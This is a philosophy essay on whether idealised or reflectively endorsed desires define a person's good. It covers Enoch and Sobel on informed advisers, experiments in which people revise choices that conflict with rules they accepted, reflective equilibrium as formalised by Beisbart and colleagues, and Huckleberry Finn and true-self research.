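These objections concern whether the adviser can exist and whether he has any authority. Enoch (2005), in *Why idealize?*, asks why anyone who bases value on desire should want an adviser. We check a watch's battery because we want an accurate reading of the time, which doesn't depend on the watch. If the time were whatever the watch showed, there would be no reason to check. Similarly, it makes sense to correct desires if they are our way of detecting what is good. But many full-information theorists hold that desires make things good, and Enoch argues that this leaves them no reason to prefer a corrected desire to an uncorrected one.

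Defenders of correcting desires could reply that it gives the right answers, such as water for Lonnie. Enoch says that a theory needs some other support, because we could devise any number of theories to fit the answers we already accept. Defenders could also point out that people trust their desires more after learning the facts. But Enoch thinks this is because people ordinarily assume that value, like the time, is there to be discovered. He concedes that his argument does not refute someone who openly proposes to revise our ordinary idea of value. Sobel (2009) points out in *Subjectivism and Idealization* that this is a large concession, since Brandt, Lewis and Railton all offered their theories in that spirit.

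Sobel's own answer is that information ensures that the desire is for the real option and not an imaginary one. Suppose a woman longs to marry her high-school sweetheart, but they are incompatible and the marriage would be unhappy. She longs for the marriage as she pictures it, so in a sense she doesn't want the marriage she would get. Sobel compares the adviser to a careful taste test for ice cream. The testers cleanse people's palates between samples and vary the order of the flavours, so that the taste of toothpaste doesn't always spoil the same one. They do this without knowing which flavour ought to win. They try to give each person an accurate experience of the flavours, and her liking then settles which is her favourite.

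Sobel's answer explains why a desire-based theory should correct false pictures of an option, but not why it should make the other corrections. For instance, Smith requires that a person's desires form a coherent set, but making them coherent would not show her what her options are like. Sobel's answer also does not show that a perfect forecast is possible. He argued in 1994 that nobody could have a perfect forecast of every first kiss, and in 2009 he still counted this among the serious problems for full-information accounts.

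Railton's position is harder to place in this dispute because he denies that Lonnie-Plus's desire makes water good for Lonnie. The facts about Lonnie's body and situation do that, and they also explain what Lonnie-Plus would want. Railton compares Lonnie-Plus to a perfectly informed physicist who assigns a probability of one in five to a certain rate of uranium decay. She does so because that is the objective probability, and her judgement does not make it so. On this view, we would consult Lonnie-Plus for the same reason we check the watch. But the objective probability doesn't depend on how anyone would respond to it, whereas Railton identifies the relevant facts about Lonnie as those on which Lonnie-Plus would base his wishes. Enoch can therefore ask why Lonnie-Plus's responses, rather than Lonnie's, should determine which facts matter.

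Enoch also argues that desire-based theories begin with actual desires because a person's good must not be alien to her. Sobel replies that people often welcome goods they did not want before. Visitors ask locals where to eat without worrying that the answer will give them someone else's desires, and parents reasonably tell children to try a food because they might like it. Enoch continued the exchange in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

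Another defender, Dorsey, thinks both sides have overlooked that idealisation can serve very different purposes. He argues that the central idea of a desire-based theory requires us to idealise people's attitudes, but not in the way most desire theorists suppose. His approach emphasises coherence among the person's attitudes more than additional facts. It would help someone whose values conflict, but it is less obviously useful to Lonnie, whose attitudes might be perfectly coherent with his false belief about milk.

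### Doing without an adviser

In *Which Desires Are Relevant to Well-Being?*, Heathwood (2019) rejects idealisation altogether. He thinks how well a person's life goes depends on her actual desires, but only those of the right kind. Someone can want a thing merely in the sense of being disposed to try to get it, but a desire matters for well-being only if she is genuinely attracted to its object.

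Derek Parfit imagines injecting you with an addictive drug that gives no pleasure. Every morning you will wake with an extremely strong desire for another injection, which you can always satisfy at once because he will give you plenty of the drug. If every satisfied desire made your life better, the addiction would benefit you. Full information may not remove the desire, since you could know all this and still want the injection. Heathwood's distinction gives a more plausible result if you are strongly disposed to take the drug but find nothing appealing about it.

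He applies the same idea to someone who spends a month resisting cigarettes and then dies of an unrelated aneurysm. Throughout the month, the smoker most wanted not to smoke, and he got what he wanted, yet it was a bad month. He found smoking attractive, and his resolution moved him to act but did not make abstaining appealing.

Lonnie seems to be a problem for this theory because he is genuinely attracted to milk. Heathwood can reply that we should compare the balance of satisfied and frustrated desires in each outcome. The milk would satisfy a craving for a few minutes, but Lonnie would then spend the night wanting to feel better. Drinking it would therefore make him worse off by his actual desires, so the theory doesn't need to appeal to what Lonnie-Plus would want.

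That reply depends on Lonnie's later discomfort. A woman whose family kept her out of school may come to take real pleasure in the few activities they allow her. She never forms the desires that her life would frustrate, so she has no frustrated desires to outweigh the satisfied ones. An informed adviser would know how much she would have enjoyed studying. Heathwood could say that she would have had more satisfied desires in another life, but he would then have to compare lives with very different desires, as Sobel's adviser does.

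### How much information is enough

Information can leave a person with more good options than she started with. Learning that a bottle contains petrol and not gin removes one reason to drink from it. But on an account based on informed desire, she also has a reason to try pineapple if she would love it once she tasted it, and the same goes for every craft, city and friendship she would love if she knew it. One adviser who could survey all these options might find hundreds of lives equally good. If no single adviser can survey them all, she has several, and they may find one another's recommendations baffling or even repulsive.

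She could respond by choosing which adviser to trust. Her choice would partly determine what kind of person she became, as Sartre told his student. But the uninformed person whose mistakes the theory was meant to correct would then make the final decision. That may be acceptable if all the advisers have ruled out the petrol and she has listened to their reasons, but even then information would only have narrowed the options she has to choose from.

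Another solution is to require less information. Murphy (1999) quotes Sobel's remark that the limitations a full-information account removes help to shape our capacity to value. If so, the adviser's problems may come from requiring full information. Norlin suggests asking what a person would want if she knew everything she was capable of knowing, which he thinks Rosati might accept.

Fumagalli (2025), in *A Defence of Informed Preference Satisfaction Theories of Welfare*, develops a view of this kind. He distinguishes ideal preferences, which a person would have with complete information and unlimited cognitive abilities, from informed preferences, which she can actually form from accurate information and careful judgement. Thaler and Sunstein's standard for a good decision relies on ideal preferences, and Fumagalli rejects it as untenable. He thinks many objections to ideal preferences,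 including those of Sobel, Rosati and Loeb, do not refute a theory based on informed ones. Informed preferences can rest on incomplete information and even be partly inconsistent, and how much information a person needs may depend on who she is and what she is choosing.

This works well for Lonnie, who only needs to learn that he is dehydrated and that milk will make it worse. But Fumagalli's flexibility makes it harder to say when someone knows enough. We can judge that Lonnie knows enough to choose a drink because we already agree that he wants to feel better and that water will help. Someone deciding whether to enter a convent might read about it, talk to nuns and stay there for a month. She might then want to join, but a second month could change her mind, and so could ten years. When we stop and accept her answer will depend partly on our judgement about what matters in the decision.

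## People shown that their choices conflict: reflective equilibrium

People can also reconsider what they want without learning anything new about their options, if they discover that two of their answers conflict. In *When Choices Are Mistakes*, Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022) asked people which rules they wanted their choices to follow, gave them choices in which many would break those rules, and then let them change the choices, the rules, both or neither.

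### Choosing a rule and then breaking it

The main experiment had 110 participants, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University, who chose between lotteries with prizes of up to $30. It used six rules from the standard theory of rational choice, including transitivity and the independence of irrelevant alternatives, under which someone who picks A from A, B and C should still pick A when only A and B are available. Coloured circles stood for the lotteries in each rule, so participants had to judge the rule in general, before they saw any particular choice it would affect.

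If a participant accepted the transitivity rule and later chose A over B and B over C, the rule could be used to select A over C for her and determine her pay. If she declined it, she would make that choice herself. On average, about 85 percent of participants accepted each rule. Some people might accept any rule an experimenter offered, or accept one to avoid making a decision, so Nielsen and Rehbeck also included the opposite of each rule. The opposite of transitivity, for example, would give C to someone who had chosen A over B and B over C. Only about 11 percent accepted these opposite rules.

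Participants then made 33 choices, most of them adapted from earlier studies in which people had often broken the rules. They broke rules they had accepted 30 percent of the time and rules they had declined 24 percent of the time, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In one typical conflict, a participant is offered a 20 percent chance of $10, a 40 percent chance of $6, or a 20 percent chance of $7, and picks the first. When the $7 lottery is removed, she switches to the 40 percent chance of $6. The $7 lottery is plainly worse than the $10 one, and its presence may have made the $10 one look better.

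In the last stage, participants saw the rule they had accepted next to the choices that broke it, with a neutral explanation of which choices would have followed the rule.

| Response | Standard rules (468 conflicts) | Opposite rules (124 conflicts) |
|---|---|---|
| Changed the choices to fit the rule | 47% | 20% |
| Gave up the rule | 13% | 35% |
| Left the conflict as it was | 37% | 33% |
| Did something else | 3% | 11% |

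Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that many of the original choices were mistakes by the participants' own standards. They quote the statistician Leonard Savage, who wrote in 1954 that preferences are entirely subjective and so cannot be in error, but that "in a different, more subtle sense they can be". On this view, a participant who switches back to the $10 lottery has corrected an error, even though nobody told her which lottery is better.

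Participants still left more than a third of the conflicts unresolved. Tiredness may explain some of these. In a version of the experiment that charged people $1 to choose for themselves, they left 33 percent of their first conflicts unresolved and 65 percent of their last. Other participants may have wanted the rule in general but with an exception for this case, which the experiment did not let them add.

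A revised choice does not always show careful thought. Nielsen and Rehbeck also ran a shorter online experiment with 500 people, using a single rule. Participants with below-average scores on a test of cognitive reflection, which contains questions with tempting wrong answers, changed their choices in 36 percent of conflicts and gave up the rule in 17 percent. Those with above-average scores did each about equally often. People who changed their choices made their first click after 28 seconds, and those who gave up the rule after 41 seconds. Those who changed their choices may have been surer that they wanted to follow the rule, or they may have found the lotteries confusing and relied on the rule instead. One participant wrote that the choices they switched were the ones they had found hardest.

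### Rules that people are willing to break

The online experiment tested the independence rule, which has long been disputed. The French economist Maurice Allais devised the best-known problem for it, in which one of 100 numbered tickets is drawn. One option pays $1 million whichever ticket comes up. The other pays nothing on ticket 1, $5 million on tickets 2 to 11, and $1 million on the rest. Many people take the certain million. In a second version, tickets 12 to 100 pay nothing under either option, and many of the same people then prefer the chance of $5 million. Under the independence rule, people should ignore any part of a decision in which the options do not differ. Switching breaks this rule because the two problems differ only on tickets 12 to 100, where both options pay the same.

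Savage made the conflicting choices when Allais gave him a problem of this kind, and later decided he had made an error. Allais thought the choices were reasonable. In *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?* (1974), Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave 29 people such problems and then an argument against the choices they had made. Few changed their minds, and many still broke the rule after reading the case for it. The group was small and the money was imaginary, but *Reconsidering mistakes* (Bayle, Dubois and Varaine, 2026) reports that two much larger studies have since found the same persistence.

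Bayle and colleagues also reanalysed Nielsen and Rehbeck's data one rule at a time. If people revise their choices because they find a rule compelling, they should revise more often to follow the rule than to follow its opposite. They found a clear difference only for transitivity and the independence of irrelevant alternatives. In a new online experiment with 451 people, they confirmed the difference for the independence of irrelevant alternatives, but it was smaller. On average, people corrected 21 percent of their violations of the rule and 7 percent of their violations of its opposite. About half of the participants had accepted the opposite rule, so many were probably not reading closely.

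They conclude that people don't regard breaking the other four rules as a mistake. This agrees with Slovic and Tversky's result for the independence rule, but the evidence on some of the others is too limited to support the conclusion. One rule required people to make the same choice whenever they faced the same two lotteries. Participants in the original experiment resolved 79 percent of their conflicts with this rule by changing their choices, a higher share than for transitivity. The comparison with the opposite rule failed because hardly anyone had accepted that rule, so it produced only seven conflicts. Bayle and colleagues acknowledge that the same-choice rule needs a larger test.

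People may also be more willing to defend their choices if they can see a reason for them. Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, therefore changed the design to show participants what both lotteries would pay on each possible draw. In one problem, the first lottery gives a 62 percent chance of at least €9, and the second a 58 percent chance. Both give a 20 percent chance of €30. A rule known as stochastic dominance therefore favours the first. But on a fifth of the draws the first lottery pays nothing and the second pays €30, so someone who would bitterly regret missing the €30 might choose the second. The study also left out the opposite rules, whose absurdity might make the standard ones look better.

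The 237 participants each considered four rules, and on average 61 percent accepted each one at the start. At the end they reviewed all the choices relevant to each rule together, whether or not they had broken it. About a quarter of the results showed a violation that the researchers could classify clearly. Of these, 30 percent were mistakes, meaning the person ended up accepting the rule and following it. The other 70 percent were intentional, meaning the person ended up rejecting the rule and still breaking it. The exception was stochastic dominance, which had about as many mistakes as intentional violations.

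This definition of an intentional violation probably includes some people who weren't paying attention. Participants had to press a button to change anything, so someone who declined a rule at the start, broke it without noticing, and clicked through the final screens would count as having rejected it on purpose. In Nielsen and Rehbeck's experiment, someone equally inattentive who had accepted the rule would have counted as leaving a conflict unresolved. The two experiments therefore differ partly in how they count people who do nothing.

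Researchers can also show people a conflict without mentioning any rule. In *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2021) asked 596 Cornell students to make hypothetical decisions about investing for retirement. The researchers presented equivalent decisions in different ways, pointed out where a student's answers differed, and let the student reconsider. On average, the new choices agreed better with almost all the standard rules. The students had not seen a rule, so they could not have been deferring to one they had accepted earlier. But they may still have assumed that the researchers wanted consistent answers.

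### From Goodman's rules to Rawls's principles

In all these experiments, a person has to decide whether to give up a general rule or a particular choice. The American philosopher Nelson Goodman thought that people justify their rules of reasoning in much the same way. In *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955), he argues that a rule of inference is justified if it fits the inferences we accept, and that an inference is justified if it fits the rules we accept. Goodman thinks this circle is virtuous because we can revise both the rules and the inferences. We amend a rule if it leads to an inference we are unwilling to accept, and we reject an inference if it breaks a rule we are unwilling to amend. For example, a man who expects whatever has happened every day so far to continue would conclude that he will never die, which gives him reason to amend his rule.

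John Rawls applied the idea to justice in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) and called the resulting fit between judgements and principles reflective equilibrium. He starts from considered judgements, such as the judgement that religious intolerance is unjust. People make these judgements confidently and in conditions that favour good judgement, so Rawls excludes any they make when they are upset or frightened, or when they stand to gain from the answer. People may still have to revise a considered judgement later if it conflicts with a well-supported principle.

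Norman Daniels developed Rawls's distinction between narrow and wide reflective equilibrium in a 1979 paper, *Wide Reflective Equilibrium and Theory Acceptance in Ethics*. In the narrow form, a person adjusts only her judgements and principles. In the wide form, she also considers rival principles and the background theories that might support them, such as theories of what persons are like or how societies work. Daniels requires these theories to have some support independent of her judgements about cases, because otherwise they would add nothing to what she already thought.

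Someone who makes the conflicting choices in Allais's problem could reach a narrow equilibrium by adopting a rule that gives extra weight to certainty. To reach a wide equilibrium, she would also ask why certainty should matter. If it matters because she would feel terrible about missing a sure million, she could look for evidence on how well people predict their own regret. She might keep her choices if the evidence suggested her prediction was right, and revise them if it didn't.

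### One round of adjustment

Suppose Ruth has £1,000 to give away and wonders how much should go to her family and how much to strangers. She is confident of four judgements. She should pay her brother's £400 dental bill before giving anything to strangers. She should buy malaria nets for strangers before buying her brother a new television or contributing to her parents' cruise. And she should spend £50 on a birthday present for her niece before spending it on nets.

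Ruth tries the principle that money should go wherever it will do the most good. It explains why nets come before the television and the cruise. But it also implies that she should leave her brother in pain if the nets would do more good, and she is surer about helping her brother than about the principle. So she changes it to "Meet my family's serious needs first, then give where the money will do the most good." The new principle fits three of her judgements but not the one about the present, since a child with a cupboard full of toys has no serious need for another.

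She could now add a second principle allowing small gifts that keep a family close. But when she thinks about it, she realises that she buys the present mainly because she always has, and that her niece would be just as pleased with an afternoon at the park. So she gives up the judgement and keeps the single principle. In this round she has revised both a principle and a judgement to make her views consistent.

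To reach a wide equilibrium, Ruth would also have to ask why her family's needs should come first. She might conclude that people owe more to those who have cared for them. That principle would support paying the dental bill, but it would apply equally to the friend who nursed her through an illness, and perhaps less to a brother who has ignored her for ten years. She would then have a reason to revise her principle about family again, even though it had seemed to fit her judgements.

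### Scoring an equilibrium

Goodman and Rawls do not say how to decide which side should give way, or when to stop. Claus Beisbart, Gregor Betz and Georg Brun offer a precise answer in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* (2021). Their model represents a person by two sets of sentences. Her commitments are everything she currently accepts, and her theory is a set of principles meant to account for those commitments. Both come from a fixed list of sentences, and the model specifies which sentences follow from which. It gives each combination of commitments and theory a score:

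Z = a × account + s × systematicity + f × faithfulness

Account measures how well the theory's implications match the person's commitments. Systematicity measures how much the theory implies relative to the number of principles it needs. Faithfulness measures how far her current commitments preserve her initial ones. Each measure is at most 1, and the weights a, s and f, which add up to 1, determine how much each matters.

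The person first chooses the theory that best combines account and systematicity, given her current commitments. She then chooses the commitments that best combine account and faithfulness, given that theory. She repeats both steps until neither changes anything.

In a simplified version applied to Ruth, account is the share of her four judgements that her theory implies, and faithfulness is the share of her original judgements that she keeps. Systematicity is 1 for a theory with one principle and 0.5 for a theory with two. In their main examples, Beisbart and colleagues use weights of 0.35 for account, 0.55 for systematicity and 0.10 for faithfulness. The last column of the table swaps the weights for systematicity and faithfulness.

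| Ruth's position | Account | Systematicity | Faithfulness | Score, original weights | Score, swapped weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One principle, still in favour of the present | 0.75 | 1 | 1 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| One principle, now against the present | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.98 | 0.86 |
| Two principles, still in favour of the present | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.95 |

With the original weights, Ruth should give up the present, as she did, but with the swapped weights she should keep it and add the second principle. Both results are equilibria, since her principles and judgements fit together perfectly in each. Which one she reaches depends on whether she cares more about having a simple theory or keeping her original judgements, and the model doesn't specify which she ought to care about more.

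The process must end, whatever the weights. Choosing a new theory leaves faithfulness unchanged, and choosing new commitments leaves systematicity unchanged, so neither step can lower the total score. The list of sentences is finite, and a person keeps her current position if another only ties with it, so she can't keep improving forever or cycle between positions. But she may stop too early, because sometimes she could raise her score only by changing her theory and commitments together, and she can change only one at a time.

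Beisbart and colleagues ran simulations with seven sentences and their negations. Two of the sentences were competing principles. In one simulation, a person starts out committed to one of these principles and to three judgements that fit the other principle better, and she ends up rejecting the principle she started with. The method can therefore overturn a general conviction as well as revise particular judgements. But the scoring gives any theory with a single principle the maximum score for systematicity, however little the principle implies. As an odd result, a person who starts with only a couple of judgements may score best by giving one up and adopting the other as her whole theory.

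Later simulations tested whether people who start with different views come to agree. In *Does Reflective Equilibrium Help Us Converge?* (2023), Andreas Freivogel found that the process tends to increase agreement but does not lead to a single result. Freivogel and Sebastian Cacean then compared several versions of the model and found that the version and the weights affect how often the process reaches the best available score. All these simulations use short lists of sentences whose logical connections are known from the start. Ruth has to work out what follows from her principles as she goes, so she might stop at a position that only seems to fit.

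### Coherence from a bad start

Suppose Ruth had begun with the judgement that her family should always come first, so that she should buy her brother a third television before buying a net for a stranger. If all her other judgements fitted this principle, she would have a perfect score of 1 from the start, and the process would never give her a reason to change her judgements.

Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath object in *Is Reflective Equilibrium Enough?* (2010) that someone can reach reflective equilibrium and still hold an unreasonable view. They imagine a man whose considered judgements include the claim that people are morally required to kill at random from time to time. He might hold it calmly and confidently, with nothing to gain from it, and reach equilibrium by bringing his other views into line with it, without making any error of method. We could avoid this result by allowing only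 reasonable judgements as starting points. Kelly and McGrath reply that the reasonableness of the final views would then depend mostly on whatever makes those starting judgements reasonable, rather than on the method.

Stephen Stich and Richard Nisbett had made a similar objection to Goodman in 1980. Many people think that after a run of reds at roulette, black is more likely to come up. If someone accepted this as a general rule and also accepted the particular inferences, the two would fit together, and by Goodman's test he would be justified in betting on black.

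Wide reflective equilibrium gives a partial answer. The gambler presumably also believes that past spins don't affect the wheel, and this belief conflicts with his rule. He could discover the conflict by thinking about how a wheel works, or by recording a few thousand spins. But Stich doubts that everyone would give up the fallacy even then. A determined gambler could revise his beliefs about wheels instead, and the method alone doesn't rule this out. The random killer is even harder to persuade, because he could reject any theory of persons we offered him.

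T. M. Scanlon defends the method by arguing that there is no real alternative to it, because anyone who proposed another way to decide would have to show that it was better by appealing to judgements and principles that seem right on reflection. Kelly and McGrath's own argument, for example, relies on our confidence that random killing is wrong. Scanlon's argument is a good reply to someone who wants to abandon reflection altogether, but it doesn't show that everyone who reflects well will end up with reasonable views. A defender of the method need not claim that they will.

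The objection is weaker when applied to a person's own tastes. If Ruth prefers tea to coffee and all her other tastes fit with this, it is hard to see what could be wrong with her starting point. But many desires depend on judgements that can be wrong. The woman whose family kept her out of school may believe that study is not for people like her, and so want only the life she has. Her beliefs and desires fit together because the same upbringing produced them, so their agreement is poor evidence that any of them is right.

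To reach a wide equilibrium, she would have to consider where these beliefs came from, and she might then stop trusting them. But if she had never met anyone like her who had studied, argument might not be enough. In *Balance and Refinement* (1993), Michael DePaul argues that people sometimes need new experiences, such as friendships or novels, to become better judges. A term of evening classes might help her more than adjusting her beliefs again. But the classes could also change the tastes by which she judges them, which is a small version of the problem Sobel's adviser faces.

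### More than one equilibrium

Swapping the weights gave Ruth two possible endpoints from the same four judgements. Those judgements could also vary. She may feel sure that she should buy her brother the television after he visits, but doubt that she should even pay his dentist after she reads about malaria. The order in which she considers the cases could matter too, as it might for Sartre's student.

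Anyone who tries to find out what a person would endorse on reflection by helping her reflect has to decide which conflicts to point out and how to present them. Nielsen and Rehbeck's participants dealt with their conflicts one at a time, while Herweg and colleagues' saw all the choices relevant to a rule together. Someone who sees that she has broken a rule once may think she made a mistake, but if she sees that she has broken it repeatedly, she may begin to doubt that she wants to follow it. An interviewer could therefore lead the same person to different equilibria without telling her anything false.

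Rawls left open whether everyone would reach the same equilibrium, and whether one person could reach more than one. Freivogel concludes from his simulations that we should accept more than one justified result, but he denies that this makes every result equally good. The process still rules out many positions. For example, Ruth could not be in equilibrium while believing both that money should go wherever it does the most good and that the dental bill comes first.

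Another reply is to rely only on what all of a person's equilibria have in common, and to treat the rest as an incomplete preference, like the student's. In both of Ruth's endpoints from her four judgements, she pays the dentist and puts nets before the television and the cruise. The endpoints differ only on the £50 present. If equilibria never differed more than this, having several would matter very little.

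The common part shrinks as we allow more starting points. If we include the week when Ruth wanted to buy the television, she no longer has a settled view about that either, and if we include every mood she has ever been in, she may have no settled views left. Rawls's conditions on considered judgements limit this somewhat, because they exclude what she thinks when she is upset. But they would not obviously exclude what she thinks in the days after a happy visit from her brother, when she is calm, confident and unusually fond of him. Someone has to decide whether that fondness distorts her judgement or reminds her of something she cares about. If Ruth decides, her answer may depend on how recently he visited.

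## Huckleberry Finn: when reflection gives the worse answer

Ruth may not be able to tell whether her fondness for her brother distorts her judgement or improves it. In Mark Twain's novel *Adventures of Huckleberry Finn*, Huck faces the same problem and wrongly trusts his conscience over his fondness for Jim, who has escaped from slavery. The two are travelling down the Mississippi on a raft. As they approach the place where Jim will be free, Huck's conscience starts to torment him, because he believes he is helping to rob Jim's owner, Miss Watson, who has never harmed Huck. When Jim says he will buy his wife and children out of slavery, or steal the children if he can't buy them, Huck is horrified on behalf of the man who owns them.

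Huck decides to paddle ashore and report Jim, and feels "light as a feather". But as he sets off, Jim calls him the best friend he has ever had, and Huck feels sick. Two men hunting for runaways ask him whether the man on his raft is black or white. Huck tries to tell them the truth, can't get the words out, and says the man is white. Afterwards he thinks he did wrong and blames his own weakness.

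Jonathan Bennett (1974), in *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn*, describes this as a conflict between sympathy and a bad morality. He points out that all of Huck's reasons favor turning Jim in. Huck can argue for it from his principles about property and gratitude, but he has only a feeling against it, and he never thinks of Jim's friendship as a reason to change his plan. If asked what he endorsed on reflection, Huck would say that he ought to have given Jim up.

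### What Huck cares about

Philosophers usually treat akrasia, or acting against one's own judgement, as a failing. Arpaly and Schroeder (1999), in *Praise, blame and the whole self*, call Huck's case inverse akrasia, because he does the right thing by acting against his moral convictions. They argue that he deserves praise for it, and that many theories can't explain why. On these theories, a person deserves credit only for what comes from their "real self", meaning their reflective judgement or their higher-order desires. Huck's motive for protecting Jim comes from neither.

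Arpaly and Schroeder propose that praise and blame depend on the whole self. An action reflects well or badly on someone to the extent that the beliefs and desires behind it are integrated into his personality. A desire is well integrated if it is deep and does not conflict with his other deep beliefs and desires. If Huck had lied to the two men only because he disliked being questioned, the lie would still have helped Jim, but it would have revealed little about Huck. His concern for Jim has grown over weeks of sharing food, danger and conversation, and it fits the kindness he shows to other people in the novel. *Inverse enkrasia and the real self* explains that, on views of this sort, a motive someone disowns may reveal more about what she truly cares about than her mistaken judgements do.

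The strongest impulse is not always the real one. An unwilling addict's craving may be stronger than anything Huck feels, but it conflicts with the addict's health, his friendships and most of his plans. Huck's case is less one-sided, because he has believed in the rights of slave-owners for as long as he has had any principles, and violating those rights makes him miserable. Integration comes in degrees, so both his concern for Jim and his sense of duty may belong to him. Arpaly and Schroeder need to show only that his concern for Jim, which he rejects, belongs to him enough to earn him praise.

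*Metapsychology*'s review of *Unprincipled Virtue*, a later book by Arpaly, considers the objection that Huck can't help himself, and imagines him saying that he doesn't even want to be nice to Jim. Huck would deserve no credit if a stammer had stopped him from saying "black", but he was stopped by the thought of Jim. The review reports Arpaly's comparison with someone who notices dust on the windowsill because he cares about a clean house. He doesn't decide to notice it, but noticing it shows what he cares about.

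It also matters what Huck responds to, and Arpaly and Bennett differ on this. Arpaly thinks Huck has come to see Jim as a person like himself, although he could not put this into words, and so he responds to what makes betraying Jim wrong. Bennett describes something closer to simple sympathy, which he compares with the feelings of a mother whose sick child screams when she tries to hand him to the doctor. If she acted on her sympathy and kept him back, the child might suffer for it. If Huck would have protected any companion who flattered him, even one who had just murdered someone, then it was partly luck that his feelings led him to do right. We would have to know how he would behave in other situations to tell which description fits him better.

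### What the case refutes

In Frankfurt's hierarchy, Huck identifies with his desire to turn Jim in, because that is the desire he wants to act on. Huck is therefore a counterexample to the claims that people always care most about what they endorse and that they do better, morally, when they act on it.

Frankfurt did not make the second claim, and he could say that Huck protects Jim against his will, which is how it feels to Huck. Watson could similarly say that Huck acts unfreely because his feelings prevent him from doing what he values. Someone can accept both descriptions and still admire what Huck did. The case shows only that we can't use these theories to determine which of his desires he would do better to follow, or which is deepest.

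The best defense of reflection is that Huck does too little of it. He never asks whether one person can own another. When he sees that his conscience and his kindness disagree, he gives up on morality and resolves to do whatever "come handiest at the time", without considering that he could revise his moral beliefs instead. He is also badly informed. Later in the novel, he is surprised to conclude that Jim loves his family as much as white people love theirs. A fully informed Huck, like the adviser who told Lonnie to drink water, would have known this from the start and might never have wanted to report Jim.

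Bennett recommends this better kind of reflection, in which people test their principles against their sympathies. His example is the poet Wilfred Owen, whose experience of the First World War turned him from an enthusiastic soldier into something close to a pacifist. But Bennett does not think sympathy should always override principle. He thinks it was right to fight on the Allied side in the Second World War, even though particular horrors might have tempted a soldier to stop. Principles also help people behave decently when they are angry or depressed and feel little sympathy for anyone. Huck has given up on principles, so Jim's safety now depends on Huck's mood.

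The reply works well for Huck, but it defends the conclusion he would have reached, not the one he did. An interviewer on the raft would have found him calm, relieved and sure of his decision. He had thought about it for some time and had nothing to gain by it, so he would have passed most practical tests of a considered judgement.

More reflection may not always help. One of Bennett's examples is Heinrich Himmler, who commanded the Nazi concentration camps. Himmler told a meeting of SS generals that most of them knew what it meant to see a thousand corpses lying together, and he praised them for having carried on while remaining "decent fellows". He understood that his victims suffered. Bennett thinks he felt some sympathy for them, and that the conflict between this sympathy and his principles gave him nausea and stomach convulsions. He vividly understood what he was doing and still followed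 his principles.

A defender of full information could answer that Himmler was far from fully informed, because he believed monstrous falsehoods about Jews. That is true, and correcting those beliefs might have removed his reasons. But we would still need a way to tell when a person has reflected enough, other than checking whether he agrees with us. Bennett admits that by a "bad morality" he means only one whose principles he deeply disapproves of, and that he can't prove his own is better. If we count Huck's feelings as deep because they are good, and Himmler's principles as confused because they are evil, we are using our own values to decide what other people really want.

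### Who decides what is real

Psychologists have found that people do this routinely. George Newman, Paul Bloom and Joshua Knobe tested it in three studies, published in 2014 as *Value Judgments and the True Self*. *Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment* (Newman, De Freitas and Knobe, 2014) describes the one closest to Huck's case. Some participants read about a man who feels a strong distaste for gay people but concludes on reflection that homosexuality is perfectly acceptable. Others read about a man who wants to sleep with men but concludes on reflection that homosexuality is wrong. Everyone then judged whether the man's belief was part of his true self.

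Liberals tended to say that the accepting belief belonged to the man's true self and the disapproving one did not, while conservatives tended to say the opposite. If people identified the true self with reflection, they would have said that both beliefs belonged to it, and if they identified it with feeling, they would have said that neither did.

Newman and colleagues also used a pair of stories loosely based on Huck. In one, a man believes in racial equality but sometimes feels drawn to discriminate and acts on the feeling. In the other, he lives in a racist culture and believes he should favour his own race, but sometimes feels drawn to treat people equally and acts on the feeling. In both, he wishes the feeling would stop. The researchers gave each of 54 undergraduates one of the stories and asked how far they agreed that the man actually valued what his feelings drew him towards, despite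 his conscious beliefs. They also asked whether his true self was drawing him towards it.

On a scale from 1 (strong agreement) to 9 (strong disagreement), the average was 4.4 for valuing equality and 6.6 for valuing discrimination. The averages for the true self were 4.1 and 5.6. The students gave similar answers for both stories when asked whether the man's feelings, or his beliefs, were drawing him that way, so they had not simply misread one of the stories. Statistically, their answers about the true self accounted for much of the difference in what they thought he valued. That analysis can't establish which judgement came first, since the same people gave both answers within minutes. The researchers also ran an experiment that directly manipulated beliefs about the true self.

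The same thing happens with weakness of will. In another of their experiments, 139 people read about a criminal who acts against his own decision. In one version, an assassin resolves to quit, but the money tempts him into another killing. In another, an assassin resolves to keep killing, but the feeling that it is wrong leads him to look for other work. Both men abandon a plan they still think best. Across these stories and similar ones about a robber, participants rated weakness of will at an average of 5.7 out of 9 when the man ended up doing wrong and 2.7 when he ended up doing right. Huck calls himself weak, but most of these participants would probably disagree.

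Lee and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, repeated the first two of the original true-self studies and confirmed their findings with a larger sample, 803 American adults compared with 130 and 201 in the originals. They did not repeat the study in which the man's feelings and beliefs conflict. Participants read about people who had changed, such as someone who used to drink heavily and had stopped, or the reverse. They rated how true the person was now being to the deepest part of themselves on a nine-point scale. The average rating was 6.8 for changes for the better and 5.2 for changes for the worse.

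Participants also read about changes that either liberals or conservatives would be expected to favour, such as a person giving up sexist views or becoming religious. They rated how much each change came from a true self that had been there all along.

| Participants | Changes towards liberal values | Changes towards conservative values |
|---|---|---|
| 414 liberals | 6.1 | 4.9 |
| 218 conservatives | 5.6 | 6.6 |

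Each side saw more of the true self in changes that suited its own politics, and the effect was considerably larger than in the original study. But when participants had to choose between the true self and a "surface self" shaped by society, they also attributed many changes for the worse to the true self, so approval wasn't the only influence. In a pair of stories about a boss, 59 percent chose the true self when the boss changed for the worse and 44 percent when the boss changed for the better. Some participants also found the sudden changes in the stories confusing. A commentary from Oxford University Press (2015) adds that the true-self effect explains only some of the differences between how people judge good and bad behaviour, and that nobody has established why it doesn't explain them all.

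These experiments test how ordinary people use the idea of a true self, so they don't show that anyone lacks one or that a particular theory of it is wrong. But they should worry anyone who sorts another person's desires into real and unreal. Suppose a counsellor believes that Ruth's resolution to put down her phone reflects the real Ruth and that her scrolling is a lapse. He may have good evidence for this, or he may just dislike phones. He could check by imagining a client with the opposite desires, who resolves to spend every evening scrolling but keeps slipping away to read novels. If he would say that the reading reflects her real self, he is not basing his judgment on what she resolved.

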